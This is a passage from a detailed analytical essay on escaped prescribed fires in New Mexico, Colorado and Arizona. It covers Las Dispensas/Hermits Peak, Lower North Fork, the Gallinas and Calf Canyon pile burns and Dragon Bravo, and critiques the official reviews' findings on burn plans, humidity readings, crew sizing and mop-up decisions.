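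Officials at the Park Service and the Forest Service told the GAO that deciding how many people a burn needs was "more art than science". Hill accepted that a fixed formula might be unwise but thought Cerro Grande had shown the limits of relying on experience alone, and asked for guidance on crew numbers and skills.

The GAO also recommended that the rules state that once a prescribed burn becomes a wildfire, the goal is to put it out as quickly as safety allows, with machinery if necessary. At Cerro Grande, crews could have used chainsaws and bulldozers instead of fire to make firebreaks on the western side, but Park Service policy was to minimize damage to the land. Some firefighters thought their commanders were still pursuing the aims of the original burn, but the commanders denied this.

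Hill also said that officials at the park, the laboratory and the national forest all knew that the most likely wildfire threat to Los Alamos came from the area Bandelier was about to burn. They could have cut firebreaks across one another's land beforehand, but the park worked inside its own boundary and nobody prepared the ground between the burn and the town.

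## Las Dispensas, 2022: a burn that was found to have followed its plan

By 2022 the federal rules covered much of what had gone wrong at Cerro Grande. They required a completed go/no-go checklist, a complexity rating made with a national guide, a technical review and a contingency plan. The Las Dispensas burn in northern New Mexico had all of these when Forest Service staff lit it on 6 April 2022. Within about five hours it had escaped and become the Hermits Peak Fire, which later merged with the Calf Canyon Fire, started by another burn in the same national forest. The merged fire was the largest in the state's history. Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* put its toll at more than 341,000 acres and 903 structures.

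Forest Service Chief Randy Moore ordered an internal review on 10 May, ten days before he paused the agency's prescribed burning nationwide, and gave the team three weeks to finish. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) concluded that the staff had followed the approved plan and that the plan complied with policy, but it also recorded several limits that the burn had exceeded. The remedy depends on which of these findings carries more weight. If people broke good rules, the agency could train or supervise them better, but if they followed the rules, the rules have to change, as the Park Service's Board concluded about Cerro Grande.

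### One plan for 20,600 acres

Las Dispensas lies in the watershed of Gallinas Creek, the main source of drinking water for about 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico. In 2000 a severe wildfire burned a small part of the watershed, and ash and sediment reached the town's water treatment works 22 miles downstream. To prevent worse damage from a larger fire, the Forest Service approved a programme of thinning and burning in 2006. Crews thinned the forest in 2008, leaving up to 25 tons of dead wood per acre on the ground.

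In 2019 a planner wrote a single burn plan for the whole 20,600-acre project area. It covered everything from burning piles of wood to lighting 2,000 acres from a helicopter. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Prescribed Fire Plan*, the planner chose the prescription to give the burn boss "the most amount of flexibility as possible". For a burn spreading across the forest floor, the prescription allowed air temperatures from 30 to 80°F and relative humidity from 12 to 60%.

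The complexity analysis assumed something narrower. One reason it gave for rating the fire risk as moderate was that crews would light only in conditions that produced low to moderate fire behaviour. But the prescription had no such restriction, and a burn boss could stay within it while burning at the hot, dry end. The reviewers found other problems of this kind:

- One part of the analysis put the chance that embers would start fires outside the unit at low, and another put it at moderate to high. On the afternoon of the burn it was 70%.
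- The first draft of the ratings noted that crews would sometimes need to bring in portable water tanks. The plan did not mention them, nor did the final ratings.
- The planner lowered the risk from project logistics from high to moderate without adding any precaution.

The burn's final rating was moderate. The reviewers thought this was too low and would have rated several elements high, but they didn't calculate a corrected total. A high rating would have ruled out the burn boss at Las Dispensas, whose qualification was one grade below the top.

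The technical reviewer praised parts of the plan in December 2019 and asked for no changes. The agency administrator approved it in January 2020 and again on 22 October 2021.

### Finding a day

The district hoped to burn Las Dispensas in the autumn of 2021, but the weather was too dry and windy. It tried again in March 2022 but cancelled because of strong winds on some days and snow and wet roads on others. On 24 March the burn boss and the agency administrator signed an ignition authorisation for all of April.

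The area was in extreme drought, the second-worst category on the US Drought Monitor. The winter's snow had begun to build up two months late. Grass that had grown after the summer rains of 2021 was dead and still standing, because there had been too little snow to flatten it. Then it snowed on the first weekend of April. According to the reviewers, the ignition authorisation cited this snow as a mitigation for the long drought, but they did not explain how it could, since the form was signed on 24 March, before the snow fell. The reasoning was poor in any case, because a light snowfall wets the surface for a few days and does little for a forest that has been drying for years.

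On 3 April the staff measured 11% moisture in small dead branches and 16% in logs, well within the prescription. But the average moisture of living conifer needles had fallen from 113% to 94% since mid-March. (The figure can exceed 100% because it compares the weight of the water with that of the dry needles.) The needles were therefore drier than the 100% that analysts usually assume when they model how fire climbs into treetops and have no measurements. The plan called for measuring the needles, but the reviewers found that the prescription set no limit for needle moisture, so the result did not require any action. The plan also told staff to monitor a national fire danger index, the energy release component, without saying what value should concern them.

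In his own account, which is among the records the U.S. Forest Service (2022) later released, the burn boss comes across as fairly cautious. He had permission to burn 1,204 acres but decided to light only Unit 10, about 150 acres. Most of it had burned before, and the surface fuel was light. The forecast was for a north-west wind, which would carry the fire away from private land. Burning this strip first would also create a buffer and make the larger autumn burns safer. When a state inmate crew cancelled two days beforehand, he asked for another engine. He had 31 people on the day, 13 more than the plan required.

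### The hours of 6 April

The forecast for the site arrived at 9:38 am. It gave the lowest humidity of the day as between 9 and 13%.

The burn boss divided his people into two groups. Alpha would work along the southern end, and Bravo would burn north and east from the site of the test fire. The crew lit the test fire at 11:34 am, according to the reviewers, though the burn boss's log says 11:47. The site was on top of a knob, in a bed of pine needles two inches deep with not much heavy wood, and the fire was slow to catch. Single trees went up in flames where heavier wood lay beneath them. At 12:34 pm the crew told the dispatch centre that the test had succeeded, and Bravo began burning downhill.

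The first spot fire started at 1:35 pm, and the holding crew put it out at once. At 1:51 the burn boss called a senior fire officer to ask for contingency resources, but only for the next day. Soon afterwards, a Bravo crew member who had lit a strip on the way down the slope lit another on the way back up, without telling anyone. The two strips burned together in heavy debris and set groups of trees alight. At 2:26 the crew found a new 10-by-20-foot spot fire outside the line. Bravo stopped lighting and contained it at a quarter of an acre. The small off-road vehicle that supplied the hose had almost run out of water.

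Bravo's firing boss wanted to wait until the holding crew was ready. He tried several times to reach the holding boss by radio but failed. The reviewers later found that some people were using the hotshot crew's private frequency. A squad leader got through for him, and the holding boss replied that there were no new spot fires. At about 3:45 the firing boss's trainee told him that they would continue, and he told Alpha. Three people took fire down the slope. The firing boss then asked the trainee to hold them back, but they were already at the bottom.

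The burn boss wanted this last piece of lighting so that he could take the fire round the north-eastern corner onto flatter ground, join it to Alpha's, and stop for the night with a tidy edge. The wind had just turned in his favour. But by 3:55 several new spot fires had started and everyone had stopped lighting.

At 4:06 the burn boss reported a dozen or so spot fires and asked for contingency resources. By 4:15 there were more than his crew could handle, and the water vehicle was empty. At around 4:20 he told everyone to pull back. Ten minutes later the fire ran uphill through the treetops. The burn boss and the district's fire management officer agreed to recommend declaring a wildfire. At 4:38 the dispatcher relayed the recommendation to the agency administrator, who made the declaration.

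At Cerro Grande, arguments over funding and rules delayed the declaration of a wildfire for hours. Nobody hesitated to declare one at Las Dispensas, and the reviewers commended the burn boss for this. But the declaration came only 43 minutes after lighting ended, and deciding sooner would not have put any more people on the hill.

### A test in the wrong fuel

The plan required a test fire in a part of the unit that was "representative of the entire burn unit" and also easy to put out. The crew chose the knob because it had so little heavy fuel, which made a fire there easy to put out, but the reviewers concluded that it did not represent the unit. The crew lit the test fire before noon, when the humidity was about 25%. By 4 pm it was 10% or lower. NWCG's list of misleading test fires includes both mistakes.

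Even so, the test gave a useful warning. Trees had caught fire wherever heavy wood lay under them, and the crew was about to burn downhill into a lot of heavy wood. The burn boss recorded the burning trees and the test's success in the same log entry. Nobody seems to have written down beforehand what result would count as a failure. If the crew had agreed to stop when any tree caught fire, they would have had to stop at noon, when they only needed to put out a few square yards of burning needles on a bare knob.

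A test in the heavier fuel might have thrown embers over the line. But the burn boss could have treated the successful test on the knob as evidence about light fuel only, and tested again when the fire reached different fuel.

### Debris that the plan left out

The heavy wood came from work meant to make the burn safer. In June and July 2021, contractors cleared the firelines, with instructions to drag the cut material at least 66 feet into the unit and leave it no more than two feet deep. This removed fuel that could have helped fire cross the line, but left it in bands a short distance inside, in places beneath trees with low branches. At the northern end, where the boundary bends sharply, the debris was close to the edge on more than one side, so embers from burning trees had only a short distance to travel to leave the unit.

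The agency administrator re-approved the plan three months after the contractors had finished, and nobody revised its description of the fuel. Planners predict fire behaviour with standard fuel models, which are numbered descriptions of the amount and arrangement of fuel. The 2019 plan used four, all for forest litter and logging debris. The reviewers thought it also needed model 12, for the heavier debris along the lines, and model 2, for the grass that had grown after thinning in 2008 let in more light. The figures below are the models' predictions for a wind of 25 miles an hour, measured 20 feet above the vegetation.

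| Fuel model | Maximum flame length (feet) | Maximum spread (66-foot chains an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the fastest in the plan | just under 8 | about 20 |
| 12, debris from the lines | about 12 | about 36 |
| 2, grass under open forest | about 11 | about 114 |

The forecast allowed for gusts of 25 miles an hour, but the wind that day never reached that speed, so the table shows the worst case rather than what happened. Even so, the plan's worst case was far too mild, because grass can carry fire more than five times as fast as the quickest fuel the planner considered.

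Some of the crew had noticed the problem. On 5 April Bravo's firing boss showed four of the hotshots round Unit 10, and they discussed whether the debris along the lines was too dense. He asked them to look at two other units as alternatives, but they burned Unit 10 the next day.

New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, said she found it hard to understand how officials could keep re-approving a plan several years old without adjusting it for the drought (Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (2022)). The 100 Fires Project (2023) similarly concluded that plans delayed for years may need new calculations of fuel and fire behaviour. The Forest Service already required an annual review of each plan, but its manual did not define that review. The reviewers asked the agency to specify whether it included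 the complexity analysis and a site visit. Otherwise, an administrator could in good faith re-sign a plan after only rereading it.

### The humidity limit

The prescription required at least 12% humidity, but the forecast minimum was 9 to 13%, mostly below that limit. In a table, the reviewers marked the forecast as outside the prescription, yet their summary refers to an area that "was forecasted to be in prescription". These statements contradict each other, and the forecast figures support the table.

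The burn boss may have discounted the forecast. People on the crew told the reviewers that forecasts for the area seldom matched the actual weather, because the mountains there create their own winds. Doubting the forecast would have been reasonable if he had not chosen Unit 10 partly because of the forecast wind. During the burn the wind blew mostly from the south-west or up the slope, not from the north-west as he had hoped. He also had few other sources of weather information. The most suitable automatic weather station had broken down for lack of maintenance, and the next nearest was on the far side of a ridge.

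A lookout therefore took readings every hour with a handheld instrument. She also recorded the temperatures of a dry and a wet thermometer. Water evaporates faster in dry air and cools the wet thermometer more, so the gap between the two temperatures indicates the humidity. The reviewers calculated the humidity from her recorded temperatures and got some much lower figures.

| Time | Humidity recorded on the day (%) | Humidity recalculated (%) | State of the burn |
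|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 30 | 30 | Crew getting into place |
| 12 noon | 25 | 24 | Test fire burning |
| 1 pm | 22 | 11 | Both groups lighting |
| 2 pm | 23 | 23 | Trees burning in the debris |
| 3 pm | 18 | 13 | Bravo paused after the spot fire |
| 4 pm | 10 | 6 | Lighting stopped five minutes earlier |

If the recalculated figures are right, the burn was outside its prescription by 1 pm, before the first spot fire, and the crew did not know. The reviewers favoured the recalculated figures partly because Alpha's firing boss had taken readings closer to these lower values. But the 1 pm figure deserves some doubt, because it would mean that the humidity halved in an hour and doubled in the next. The recorded air temperature also dropped by six degrees between 1 and 2 pm and rose by five in the following hour. A shifting mountain wind or one misread thermometer might explain these changes.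 The plan also called for the dew point, which would have helped to settle the question, but nobody recorded it. The reviewers wrote that the instrument had read nearly 10 percentage points too high, but its readings were that far above the recalculated figures only at 1 pm. The difference was four or five points at 3 and 4 pm, and there was none at 11 am and 2 pm.

The contingency plan required the crew to take readings every half-hour instead of every hour if the humidity fell close to 12% or the wind stayed near 8 miles an hour for 20 minutes. They never did, and the reviewers listed this among the failures, but it probably made less difference than the list suggests. By the crew's readings, humidity first came close to 12% at 4 pm, after they had stopped lighting. The trigger depended on the same instrument that was giving them falsely reassuring readings, and it only required them to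 measure more often. A reading at 3:30 might have discouraged them from lighting again at 3:45, but no rule required one unless the 3 pm reading had been lower.

The reviewers noted that if conditions left the prescription, the crew planned to stop lighting and build a line across the unit to contain what was burning. That plan assumed the fire would stay manageable once people stopped adding to it. But by mid-afternoon several hours' worth of fire was burning in heavy debris, and the air kept drying after lighting stopped. A limit on lighting has to leave enough margin for the fire already burning, and a forecast minimum humidity of 9 to 13% left none.

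### How many people it would have taken

The plan set its crew size by comparing how fast an escaped fire would spread with how fast people could clear a line around it. In fuel model 10, the fastest it considered, a fire would advance 22.8 chains an hour, or about 1,500 feet. The planner concluded that the crew had to be able to build line faster than that.

That would be enough for only one side of the fire. A crew has to build line up both flanks of a spreading fire and close it in front. If the fire moves 22.8 chains an hour, the crew needs to build at least 2 × 22.8 = 45.6 chains an hour. The flanks are also longer than the straight distance the fire has travelled, because they bulge outwards, and the fire keeps moving until the crew gets round the front. The reviewers ran CONTAIN, a module for this purpose in the same software the planner had used, and found that the crew would need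 to build at least 48 chains an hour (about 3,170 feet) on the most optimistic assumptions, more than twice what the plan had asked for.

Even the 31 people who turned out were probably too few, although the burn boss and his superiors thought they were ample because the plan required 18. If 18 people could build at most 22.8 chains of fireline an hour, then 31 working at the same rate would build about 39, which is still not enough. The real figure is uncertain, because hotshots work faster than most crews but some of the 31 had other jobs, such as running the burn or dealing with the public. The plan had also counted on several people working as engine crews, but the engines could not reach most of Unit 10, so these people had to dig by hand. In any case, the calculation covers only a single fire in moderately fast fuel, and at 4:06 pm the crew faced a dozen fires, some in fuel the planner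 had never modelled.

Policy did not require anyone to run CONTAIN. But according to the complexity analysis, the planner arrived at 18 people partly through "contain runs" for all four fuel models, and the reviewers found that nobody had done any. The technical reviewer did not notice that the results were missing. An agency administrator who read the analysis would have believed that the number was based on a calculation designed for the purpose.

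The contingency resources could not make up the shortage. When the dispatch centre called on them at 4:25 pm, they were at an annual spring training meeting in the town of Taos, nearly two hours away according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Findings in fire report ‘incredibly disturbing’* (2022). Aircraft began dropping retardant at 7 pm, and crews from the meeting reached the fire at 8. The forest had no helicopters under contract yet because it was early in the season. The district had picked a week when the weather suited the burn but most of its possible reinforcements were at the meeting. The burn boss knew about the meeting, since he had arranged for more people to come on the Friday, after it finished.

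### Consistent with policy, and a cause of the escape

The reviewers assessed whether each part of the plan was consistent with policy and whether it contributed to the escape. On consistency with policy, they answered "yes" in 27 of their table's 28 rows and "not applicable" in the other. In the eight rows below, they answered "yes" to both questions.

| Part of the plan | Consistent with policy? | Contributed to the escape? | What was wrong with it |
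|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity summary and final rating | Yes | Yes | The rating was too low |
| Description of the area | Yes | Yes | It left out the grass and the debris along the lines |
| Prescription | Yes | Yes | It allowed burning at the hot, dry end, and conditions went past its limits |
| Organisation and equipment | Yes | Yes | The planner did not use CONTAIN |
| Holding plan | Yes | Yes | The minimum crew was too small to stop fire outside the line |
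| Contingency plan | Yes | Yes | The extra crews were inadequate for the faster fuels |
| Complexity analysis (appendix) | Yes | Yes | It contained a series of small underestimates |
| Fire behaviour modelling (appendix) | Yes | Yes | It left out two fuel models, CONTAIN and any modelling of crown fire |

A part of the plan evidently counted as consistent if the planner had completed it as the national standard required. The standard called for a holding plan with a minimum crew, and this plan had one, so the section was complete even though the crew number was wrong. The signatures met the same test, because the planner, the technical reviewer and the administrator had all signed in the right places, although none of them had corrected a mistake made in 2019.

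Several of these errors also depended on one another. The planner left out the faster fuels, so the predicted spread was too slow, and that prediction led to a small crew. The complexity analysis then cited the calculated crew size as a reason to lower the safety risk from high to moderate. Someone who checked the rating against the crew size, or the crew size against the predicted spread, would have found that they matched.

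### Did the staff follow the plan?

The table concerns the written plan. Whether the crew followed it is a separate matter, and there the reviewers' conclusion is harder to accept. Moore went furthest in his foreword, where he wrote that the employees had "followed all procedures and policies". The review itself contains at least five departures from the plan:

- The test fire had to be representative of the unit, and it was not.
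- Humidity was below the 12% minimum for at least an hour, and the moisture of the finest dead fuel was 4% against a minimum of 5%.
- The crew did not increase the frequency of weather readings.
- They did not record dew points.
- Everyone was supposed to sign in at the briefing. Some did not, and nobody ticked off the list of topics.

The missing signatures had no effect on the fire. The humidity is more debatable, because a burn does not necessarily breach its plan when the weather changes after ignition. The prescription forbids lighting or continuing outside the limits. By the crew's own readings, they had stopped lighting before the humidity fell below 12%. The reviewers were careful to say only that the crew believed they were within the limits, which seems a fair judgement of the staff's good faith.

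The test fire and the forecast are different. The crew could see without instruments that the fuel on the knob was lighter than the fuel below it, and the burn boss had the forecast two hours before ignition. The reviewers also found that the crew did not stop or put out the burn "after clear indications of high fire intensity". These facts are hard to reconcile with a simple statement that everyone followed the plan. The table doesn't resolve this, because it has no row for the monitoring section, which contains the requirements for weather readings and dew points. The test fire section has a passing mark in the table; its wording was sound, but the crew did not follow it.

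The burn might have escaped even if the crew had taken every reading correctly, lit the test fire in a typical part of the unit and judged it acceptable. They would still have had a plan that ignored the grass and the debris, a crew large enough for only half the job, and reinforcements in Taos. Refusing to light on a forecast of 9 to 13% humidity was a more certain way to prevent the escape. The written limit gave the burn boss grounds to refuse but did not force him to, because he could tell himself that the humidity might not fall below 13%.

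The review is internal, and an agency has reasons to prefer a finding that its staff complied. Such a finding protects employees, who may otherwise refuse to run burns, and it may make them more willing to talk to investigators. It also frustrated people who had lost their homes and wanted someone to answer for the fire. The governor complained that nobody appeared to have been held to account. Whatever their motive, the reviewers published the evidence against their main finding.

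### The backlog and the people who had doubts

The forest's staff had lost much of the previous three years to delays. A government shutdown sent most of them home in the winter of 2018–19. From September 2019 to October 2020, a court injunction protecting the Mexican spotted owl restricted burning and thinning throughout the region, and the pandemic began during that time. The reviewers wrote that these delays had made staff at both the forest and district levels, including the burn boss, feel an urgency to catch up.

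National targets added to the pressure to burn. Over the previous dozen years, the Forest Service had deliberately burned an average of 1.4 million acres a year. It expected to need between 2.5 and 4 million to meet the goals set after the November 2021 infrastructure law. Meanwhile, it had fewer days to burn on. In the owl's habitat, breeding-season restrictions had pushed burning towards the start and end of the year, when suitable days are rarer and fewer seasonal staff are at work. The Las Dispensas burn was outside the habitat, but it used the same staff and had to fit into the same calendar.

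District employees told the reviewers that they felt pressure to "accomplish the mission", and the reviewers thought this "may have led to taking greater risk". They did not report how many people said so or trace any particular decision to it. But the district had called the burn off repeatedly in the autumn and in March, and on the day the burn boss chose an eighth of the area he was allowed to burn, which suggests that they were not only trying to add to their acreage. The pressure more plausibly explains why they went ahead on that Wednesday. After months of cancellations they had a cool day with light winds, smoke that would disperse well and a hotshot crew on hand, and the only figure that counted against burning was a range that overlapped the limit. The burn could have waited, since it was partly intended to make the autumn's work easier, but waiting for better weather could take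 years.

When the district called members of the public before the burn, some of them also raised concerns about the drought and the wind. According to a note in the burn's file, most responses were positive, and staff assured people that they were taking every precaution.

Some of the crew were uneasy as well. The reviewers reported that on several occasions, both before ignition and after the test fire, people felt that the dry conditions would make the burn difficult and more dangerous, "but they accepted the assignment". The reviewers gave this one sentence, as a sub-point under their finding about the test fire, and did not report whether anyone had told the burn boss. At about 5:10 pm, when the fire had been a wildfire for half an hour, the hotshots' superintendent said he wasn't comfortable sending his crew to work on the southern side, and they left for the night against the burn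 boss's advice.

The reviewers suggested that the Forest Service consider requiring the firing boss and the holding boss to confirm in writing that they agreed with the test fire or the go/no-go decision. They also proposed requiring a district to ask the forest supervisor or regional forester for permission to burn on days forecast to reach agreed danger thresholds, and to explain how it would manage the extra risk. The second proposal seems stronger. A firing boss who feels the same pressure as the burn boss may sign as readily as he accepted the assignment, whereas a supervisor in another office would have had to write down why a forecast of 9% was acceptable when the limit was 12%.

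## Lower North Fork, Calf Canyon and Dragon Bravo: fires that spread after a period of watching

The Las Dispensas burn escaped while 31 people were working on it. Sixteen days later it merged with the Calf Canyon fire, which came from piles of wood that crews had burned in the same district in January and then left. Some of that wood kept smouldering until April.

A fire like this can pass every check on the day of ignition. It spreads because someone later judges that it is over, or that it is well enough under control to need fewer people. That decision is less formal than the decision to light a fire, which requires a completed checklist. It depends on what the plan requires for mop-up and patrol, and otherwise on judgement.

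### Lower North Fork, March 2012

On Thursday 22 March 2012, the Colorado State Forest Service burned a 50-acre unit south of Conifer, Colorado, on land owned by Denver's water utility. Machines had shredded the brush and small trees over much of the unit and left the pieces on the ground. After the fire escaped, the governor and the president of Colorado State University appointed an independent team, whose hour-by-hour account appears in the Colorado Department of Natural Resources' *Lower North Fork Prescribed Fire* (2012).

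The day of the burn went well. The burn boss, the firing boss and the holding specialist all agreed to the go/no-go checklist, so this burn already had the extra signatures that the Las Dispensas reviewers would suggest ten years later. Flames mostly stayed below three feet, and crew members agreed that the fire "behaved very nicely". But the crew did not light the whole interior, and some damp timber in the ravines hardly burned, which left fuel inside the lines.

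On Friday, 34 people with five engines, more than twice what the plan required, did the mop-up. Mop-up is slow because crews have to soak, dig up and stir anything still hot, so they often make a cold band around the edge and leave the middle to burn itself out. The plan called for a band two to three chains deep (132 to 198 feet), and the crew reached about 200 feet. They had good reason to stay out of the middle, where an engine captain cut down two dead trees and heard at least four more fall. They were also warned not to work too far inside.

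A cold band can fail if embers from the middle fly over it or land in it and ignite remaining fuel. Both are unlikely in a light wind and much more likely in a strong one, so a band that is deep enough on Friday may not be deep enough on Monday. In this case, the staff reduced the watch while the forecast for Monday got worse.

| | Forecast for Monday's wind | People at the burn | What they saw |
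|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 March | Site forecast did not mention it | 34 | One small spot fire, which they put out; by evening, no smoke within 132 feet of the road |
| Saturday 24 March | "Fairly strong" in the morning forecast; fire weather watch at 2:09 pm | 1 | Two smokes well inside the unit |
| Sunday 25 March | Red flag warning at 12:15 pm, gusts up to 50 mph | 0 | – |
| Monday 26 March | Gusts up to 60 mph in the 5:51 am forecast | 3 | The same two smokes, until the wind rose |

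On Saturday, the man on patrol walked and drove round the unit and left at about 1 pm. One of the two smokes came from deep duff, the layer of decaying needles on the forest floor. On his way home he took down the highway signs about the burn, hoping that anyone who saw smoke would then call 911. He described the conditions to the burn boss and the district forester, and they made the important decision that nobody needed to go on Sunday.

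They based this on accurate observations that the edge was cold and the remaining heat was far from it. But they made those observations on calm days, and that morning's forecast had already included Monday's wind and the greater fire danger it would bring.

KUNC's *Forest Service Crews had Insufficient Data on Weather, Unburned Vegetation* (2012) asked why nobody had watched the burn for the recommended three days. The missed Sunday patrol probably mattered less than this implies. It would most likely have found the same two smokes that were there on Saturday and Monday, and Monday's patrol did not treat them as a problem. By then both the burn boss and the patrol leader had received pager messages about the red flag warning. The patrol leader and two firefighters arrived at about 10 am, checked the lines, decided that no more mop-up was necessary, and packed up the water tank, pump and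 hose. The burn boss spent part of the morning at another site, where he declared a different burn out.

The three had finished packing by about 12:30. Within twenty minutes the wind had picked up, and embers were landing "like fleas" in the burned strip along the edge and igniting what remained there. The patrol leader drove down to a creek to fill a 70-gallon tank. One of the firefighters radioed for an engine but said they needed no more people. They put out two desk-sized spot fires. At about 1:30 pm, with his tank empty, the patrol leader found a third, about ten feet by ten, in shredded wood outside the line. Embers had started a fire in the same dip the previous October.

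By 1:50 that fire covered an acre and a half. It had grown about 650-fold in 20 minutes, doubling roughly every two minutes. Local fire departments began to arrive at 2 pm, and at 2:30 the patrol leader declared an escape. The fire killed three people and destroyed or damaged 27 homes, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* (2023). Wildfire Today's *Report released for Colorado’s Lower North Fork escaped prescribed fire* put the burned area at 4,140 acres and noted that the official review did not cover the deaths or the disputed evacuation.

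The reviewers called the wind the catalyst. They also listed the leftover heat and fuel, the customary 200-foot band, and the expectation that crews would soon be needed at other wildfires. That expectation may explain why the patrol packed up the hose so quickly. Their last factor was that forecasts of weather and fire behaviour "did not/could not" predict everything that happened. This is too lenient about the wind, because Monday morning's forecast was for gusts of up to 60 miles an hour, and gusts at ground level reached 55. The weather service had warned of them two days ahead, but nobody worked out how much more of the unit had to be cold before they arrived.

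The team recommended mop-up standards that depend on how much of the fuel has burned and on the predicted weather. It also wanted to replace the Keetch-Byram drought index, NWCG's example of a threshold for long burns, with measures such as the moisture of large logs. A separate investigation by the sheriff found that the staff had followed or exceeded the burn plan and committed no crime, Wildfire Today reported. The fire could still escape because the plan fixed the depth of the cold band in advance, whatever the weather.

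### Snow in place of a fireline

Thinning a forest leaves behind branches and small trunks, which crews often pile up and burn in winter. The fire can't spread if snow covers the ground between the piles until they are out, so a few people can burn many piles without cutting a line around each.

In the autumn of 2017 the Pecos/Las Vegas district, which would later run the Las Dispensas burn, lit piles in the Gallinas watershed after an early storm had left several inches of snow. The snow soon melted, and no significant rain or snow fell until 11 February, when the nearest weather station recorded only 0.16 inches. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) found that the method had worked in winters with normal snow and that staff had expected another, although a La Niña pattern was setting in, which brought the region a warm, dry winter. Staff had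 already had a warning at Calf Creek, an earlier pile burn in the same watershed, where the fire became hard to control once the snow had gone and small spot fires started on private land.

Fire crept away from the piles but stayed within the project area for weeks. On 29 December the district decided to put out one part of it. On 18 January the district declared that part a wildfire, because ash might wash into the town's water supply and because the district was short of people. Some crews it had asked for help thought they were free to refuse. Burn bosses took turns so that each could have days off, and people from outside the district lost track of who was in charge.

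The administrator's authorisation for this burn ran from 1 November to 1 December. It limited when people could light piles, but the piles kept burning long after it lapsed, and nobody had to approve that.

The reviewers again concluded that the staff had followed the plan and that the plan complied with policy. Most of the recommendations are in a second document, the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire FLA* (2018). An FLA, or facilitated learning analysis, collects the views of those involved instead of assigning blame. The Gallinas FLA recommended a checklist for burn bosses, more in-person conversations between them and their superiors, better ways for employees to give feedback and a review of how the forest planned its projects. These were sensible responses to the confusion. But the analysis also recorded a "professional disagreement" over whether crews needed to cut lines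 around the units, and its recommendations did not settle that question or cover what staff should do the next time the snow melted early.

### Calf Canyon, 2022

Four years later, in another dry winter, the district burned more piles in Gallinas Canyon under a plan that covered piles anywhere in the district. The U.S. Forest Service (2022) made that plan public after the fire. According to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022), crews lit the piles over several days in January, under varying amounts of snow, and concluded the burn on 29 January. Three snowfalls followed. On 9 April someone reported smoke near the piles.

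Wood under ash and soil can burn for months without a flame. Little air reaches it, so it burns slowly, and the ash keeps the heat in. Snow cools the surface, but the meltwater may never reach the hot wood. In spring the cover dries out, and once wind blows the ash away, the wood gets more air and may ignite any dry grass beside it.

A cold pile with snow on top looks the same whether or not its centre is still burning, so the absence of smoke in February was very weak evidence that the fire was out. Having many piles makes this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has 1,000 piles and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying hot until spring. The chance that at least one does is about 63%, but a crew that dug into 50 of them would find nothing 95% of the time. Real piles aren't independent, because a dry winter makes every pile more likely to stay hot, so a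 method that has worked for ten snowy years may fail in several places at once.

The crew that went to the smoke on 9 April found a 1.5-acre fire and cut a line around it. The Hermits Peak Fire was then three days old and a few miles away. According to a Forest Service statement in NM Fire Info's *Fire Investigators Determine Cause of Calf Canyon Fire* (2022), crews kept monitoring the small fire for "the next couple of days" to make sure there was no heat near its edge. This was the second decision to reduce effort and, like the one at Lower North Fork, it relied on evidence that the edge was cold. This time the staff had much less reason to trust that evidence, because the fire had already kept burning through ten weeks that should have put it out.

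Aircraft with heat sensors were also mapping the Hermits Peak Fire on most nights, and Wildfire Today (2022) searched the flight records for heat from the piles. Analysts noted heat there on the evening of 8 April, the day before anyone reported smoke, and again on 10 and 11 April. They noted none on five flights between 13 and 18 April. On 20 April they found intense heat in two places, and a day later the Calf Canyon Fire covered about 220 acres.

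The aircraft were mapping a different fire, so it is unclear whether the five flights with blank results covered the piles, or whether the analysts were looking for anything so small. Those results could still have reassured someone. The detections on 10 and 11 April are better evidence, because they mean that something was still burning inside the line after the crew had finished it. It is not known whether the people watching the edge saw these results. A crew could have found out whether the piles were still burning by checking each one with a handheld heat sensor.

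The Forest Service said the fire "reignited" on 19 April. Wildfire Today objected that the piles had never gone out. If so, drier ground or more wind would have been enough to spread the fire that day, and the mistake was to have stopped checking the piles a week before.

On 22 April the wind near Las Vegas, New Mexico, blew steadily at 40 to 50 miles an hour, with gusts up to 67, and the humidity fell to 6%. The Hermits Peak Fire had been quiet for several days and crews had nearly contained it. That afternoon the Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon fires both ran 11 miles in narrow parallel strips, then spread sideways until they met.

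A third fire started the same day. Cerro Pelado, near Jemez Springs, burned more than 45,000 acres and 10 buildings, according to KOB's *Forest Service*. It probably came from another pile burn in the same national forest, which had also smouldered under wet snow. The Rio Rancho Observer's *Forest Service to blame for Cerro Pelado Fire near Jemez Springs* reported that fire crews had checked those piles as recently as 20 April, two days before the fire. The cause is less certain than at Calf Canyon, and a first investigator could not determine it. In a second team's report (U.S. Forest Service, 2023), an investigator describes digging into eleven piles and finding heat in three, all of it within a foot of the surface, but he could not tell whether the heat had lasted since the winter or the wildfire had relit the wood. Firefighters in the region now check piles with handheld heat sensors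 and drones.

### Dragon Bravo, July 2025

Lightning started the Dragon Bravo Fire on 4 July 2025 on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon, where there was a historic lodge, staff housing and a visitor centre. Because it was a wildfire, it had no burn plan, prescription or burn boss. On 6 July the park's superintendent, who was also the agency administrator for the fire, chose to "confine and contain" it. The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026) defines this as keeping a fire inside a set area with the help of natural or built barriers. Under full suppression, crews try to put the whole fire out.

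Managers in the West often let lightning fires burn for the health of the forest (KNAU, 2025), and at first they had little reason to treat Dragon Bravo differently. During the first week, 110 people worked on the fire, strengthening the lines around it while it grew slowly or moderately (National Park Service, 2026).

The superintendent reaffirmed the strategy on 9 July and again on 11 July. The Interior reviewers found no documented reassessment of whether it was still workable on either date, although there were several reasons for one:

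- During this period the fire passed the features that were supposed to contain it and crossed a road that the plan had designated as a control line.
- Embers were starting new fires ahead of it.
- On 10 July another wildfire, White Sage, threatened the only highway out, and the park evacuated about 500 visitors.
- A formal assessment of risk and complexity on 11 July suggested that the fire had become too much for a local team.

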